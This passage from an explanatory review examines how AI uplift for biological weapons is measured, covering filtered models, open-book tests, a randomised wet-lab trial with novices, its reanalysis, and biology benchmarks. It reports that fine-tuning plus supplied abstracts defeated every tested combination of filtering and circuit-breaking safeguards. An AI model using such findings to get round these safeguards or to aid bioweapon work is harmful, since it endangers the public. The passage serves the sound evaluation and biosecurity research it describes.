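Organisations that test frontier models now largely accept this view. Anthropic sets its thresholds for biological weapons by the help a model could give, not by the facts it stores. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a PhD can give. The institute therefore also tests whether models can write protocols and solve laboratory problems.

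There is also a practical reason to test what people achieve with the model. The results reflect the people's own knowledge and tools, which a list of facts the model lacks cannot.

### Facts that a model can look up

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use facts they had never learned. They had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered them both closed-book and open-book (with the relevant abstract in the prompt).

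The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Those also trained with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answers even when given the abstract, so a safeguard added after training can compensate for a weakness of filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood retraining followed by an open-book test.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can connect a model to a search tool can also use the tool themselves, so the model is likely to offer limited uplift. This argument is persuasive for their own test, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. It is less persuasive when the hard part is finding the right paper, understanding it or combining it with others, none of which the test covered.

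*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models help novices who already have the internet. The novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could also use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

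If searching were enough, the models should have helped much less than they did. But the models had stored knowledge and, in some cases, a search tool, so the study cannot show how much a filtered model with the same tool would have helped. The sample was also small. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and another 47 did the coding tasks, typically one each.

A model may also infer a fact that it has neither stored nor looked up from other facts it has. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that comes close to measuring this. Seven academics provided 21 experimental results that they had not yet shared publicly, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. A model that does well must be reasoning from other knowledge, because the results were not available to learn.

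Specialised software can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents, which can browse the web and run programs. Many scored at or near 80 percent when asked which biological tool suited a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also operate two such tools, though most did so inconsistently. These tools are trained on large biological datasets, so a language model that can run them has access to knowledge that no closed-book test of the model would detect.

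### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether a knowledgeable model makes people capable comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and either had ten or fewer participants or covered a short period.

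The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory production of a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group with AI could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

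The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it, and five without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from pooled results | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

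The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, so 1 means no difference. The brackets give 95 percent intervals or P values from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from the models. Among all participants, the difference was not significant for any single task. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of that group reached the step, which suggests that models helped people start and make progress even when they did not finish.

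With only nine successes on the main outcome, the trial had just a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They forecast success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

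The result therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues put the upper limit of the benefit for a typical task at about 2.6 times the success rate. Zhang and colleagues, using models of the same generation, put the lower limit for computer-based tasks at about the same figure. Accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory are different measures, but the contrast suggests that novices benefited much more from the models on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory.

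### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation is that the models could supply enough information but the participants lacked the skill to use it. Some of the trial's results fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often beat novices using models, so people failed to match what the models could do even on tasks without laboratory work.

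But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 participants with models who requested any materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

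The notebooks told against this explanation. Many participants had requested extra materials along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, however skilled they were, so the overall success rate breaks down as

12/60 = 29/60 × 12/29, or 20% ≈ 48% × 41%.

The first factor is the share of people who made the right choices, and the second is the share of those who then succeeded by hand. If everyone had chosen correctly and 41 percent had still succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways.

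According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to poorly written prompts. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much late-2026 models could help a novice. It is also weaker evidence than it first appeared that a model can have the knowledge without being useful, because correct advice was one of the things the participants lacked.

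A test of current models provides better evidence of that gap. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects, up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint improved their choices enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge, although, as with other hints, some of the improvement may have come from information in the hint itself.

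Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results, some from work in a real laboratory. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but that alone does not establish uplift, since some novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues succeeded without any model.

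### Which kinds of knowledge the tests reach

People who doubt that AI could help an amateur often point to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills that differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually haven't. Some is physical, such as a steady hand, and some belongs to a team whose members each know a part. A model can learn expert judgement from text if anyone has written it down, and testers can ask about it.

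The table sets these distinctions beside what question-and-answer tests can measure. The learning times are estimates by Jia and colleagues.

| Kind of knowledge | Time a beginner needs to learn it | What question-and-answer tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts | Not estimated | Whether the model gives the fact when asked |
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Almost nothing about the user's skill |
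| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Whether the model can write or correct the steps |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Much of what the model knows, since the remedies are documented |
| Diagnosing new failures | Years | Some of the model's judgement, if experts can write realistic cases |

Jia and colleagues conclude that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have. The trial partly supports this conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. However, only about 6 percent of all participants completed the three core tasks, so learning individual skills in weeks did not mean people could do the whole job.

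Developers' tests also differ in which of these kinds of knowledge they cover. Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' tests in June 2025 and found three public benchmarks in common use. They thought WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz. LAB-Bench, an older test unrelated to *LabBench*, includes a section in which models look for errors that the test writers have put into published protocols. Ho and Berg questioned what this measures, since an attacker could read the correct version. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three because its questions cover practical laboratory problems and draw on tacit knowledge.

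None of the three assesses whether a person can do the physical work or obtain a laboratory. Ho and Berg therefore concluded that developers' tests made the risk plausible but did not provide strong evidence that models could enable an amateur. They thought physical trials were probably needed, but warned that these could also mislead. A trial may overestimate the danger if it provides equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and underestimate it if participants have less time or determination than an attacker.

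### What has changed since that review

Models have moved up the series of tests described in the Planned Obsolescence essay. When the essay appeared, models were well below PhD level at working out what had gone wrong with a protocol. The UK AISI report found that they had overtaken PhD-level experts at this, and at writing protocols and answering open-ended questions. The essay predicted that models might match experts on the existing tests by 2025 or 2026 while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

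Developers have responded with tests that rely less on recall. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. According to Turner, OpenAI also reported testing whether GPT-6.2 can invent new methods in computational biology and how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out by itself. These tests are closer to real work than WMDP, but they still take place on a computer.

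Hong and colleagues have since run the kind of physical trial that Ho and Berg called for, but it does not address much of Ho and Berg's objection about infrastructure. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain materials or set up a workplace. They also practised the steps separately, not as one continuous project. The essay in Planned Obsolescence had proposed a harder trial, in which non-experts would each get $50,000 and do everything themselves, from buying equipment to producing a relatively harmless virus.

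Some developers' disclosures have improved. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they tested for biological risk. xAI has since joined the developers that say their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

Automation may also make manual skill less of a barrier. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) notes that such a system reduces the practical expertise its users need, though people still had to build it, prepare materials and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work this way.

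### What a missing fact can still show

Defenders of knowledge tests can accept nearly all of this. They need to claim only that a person cannot succeed without a certain piece of knowledge and cannot get it from the model. In the reanalysed trial, for example, 31 of the 60 participants chose the wrong materials or method in their last attempt, which left them no chance of success however good their manual skills were.

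The illustration also shows a limit of factual tests. To choose correctly, participants or their models had to analyse information that the organisers had supplied. A model could have scored well on a closed-book test of biology facts and still given the wrong advice, or scored badly and still worked out the right answer. To rule out that a model could help with this step, a tester would have had to set it the step as a task.

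SecureBio proposes using laboratory studies to find out which test results predict real uplift. Medical researchers do something similar when they measure an immune response to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. If a trial's records show where a model misled participants, testers can turn those mistakes into questions and put them to every new model, which would be much quicker than running another trial. Rodriguez and colleagues have done part of this work by identifying mistakes that newer models avoid. Nobody has yet shown how much avoiding them improves people's results in the laboratory.

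That tests are faster than trials may matter more than that they are cheaper. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, as the main barrier to more trials, ahead of cost. It recommends running a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks. Between trials, developers would still have to rely on tests.

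How much protection a missing fact gives also depends on who is asking. A novice may need help with so many things that the attempt would fail even if the model knew that fact. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and can spot bad advice, so a single fact could matter much more if it is hard to find elsewhere. The trial by Hong and colleagues involved only novices, and GovAI recommends piloting studies now of how much models help experts.
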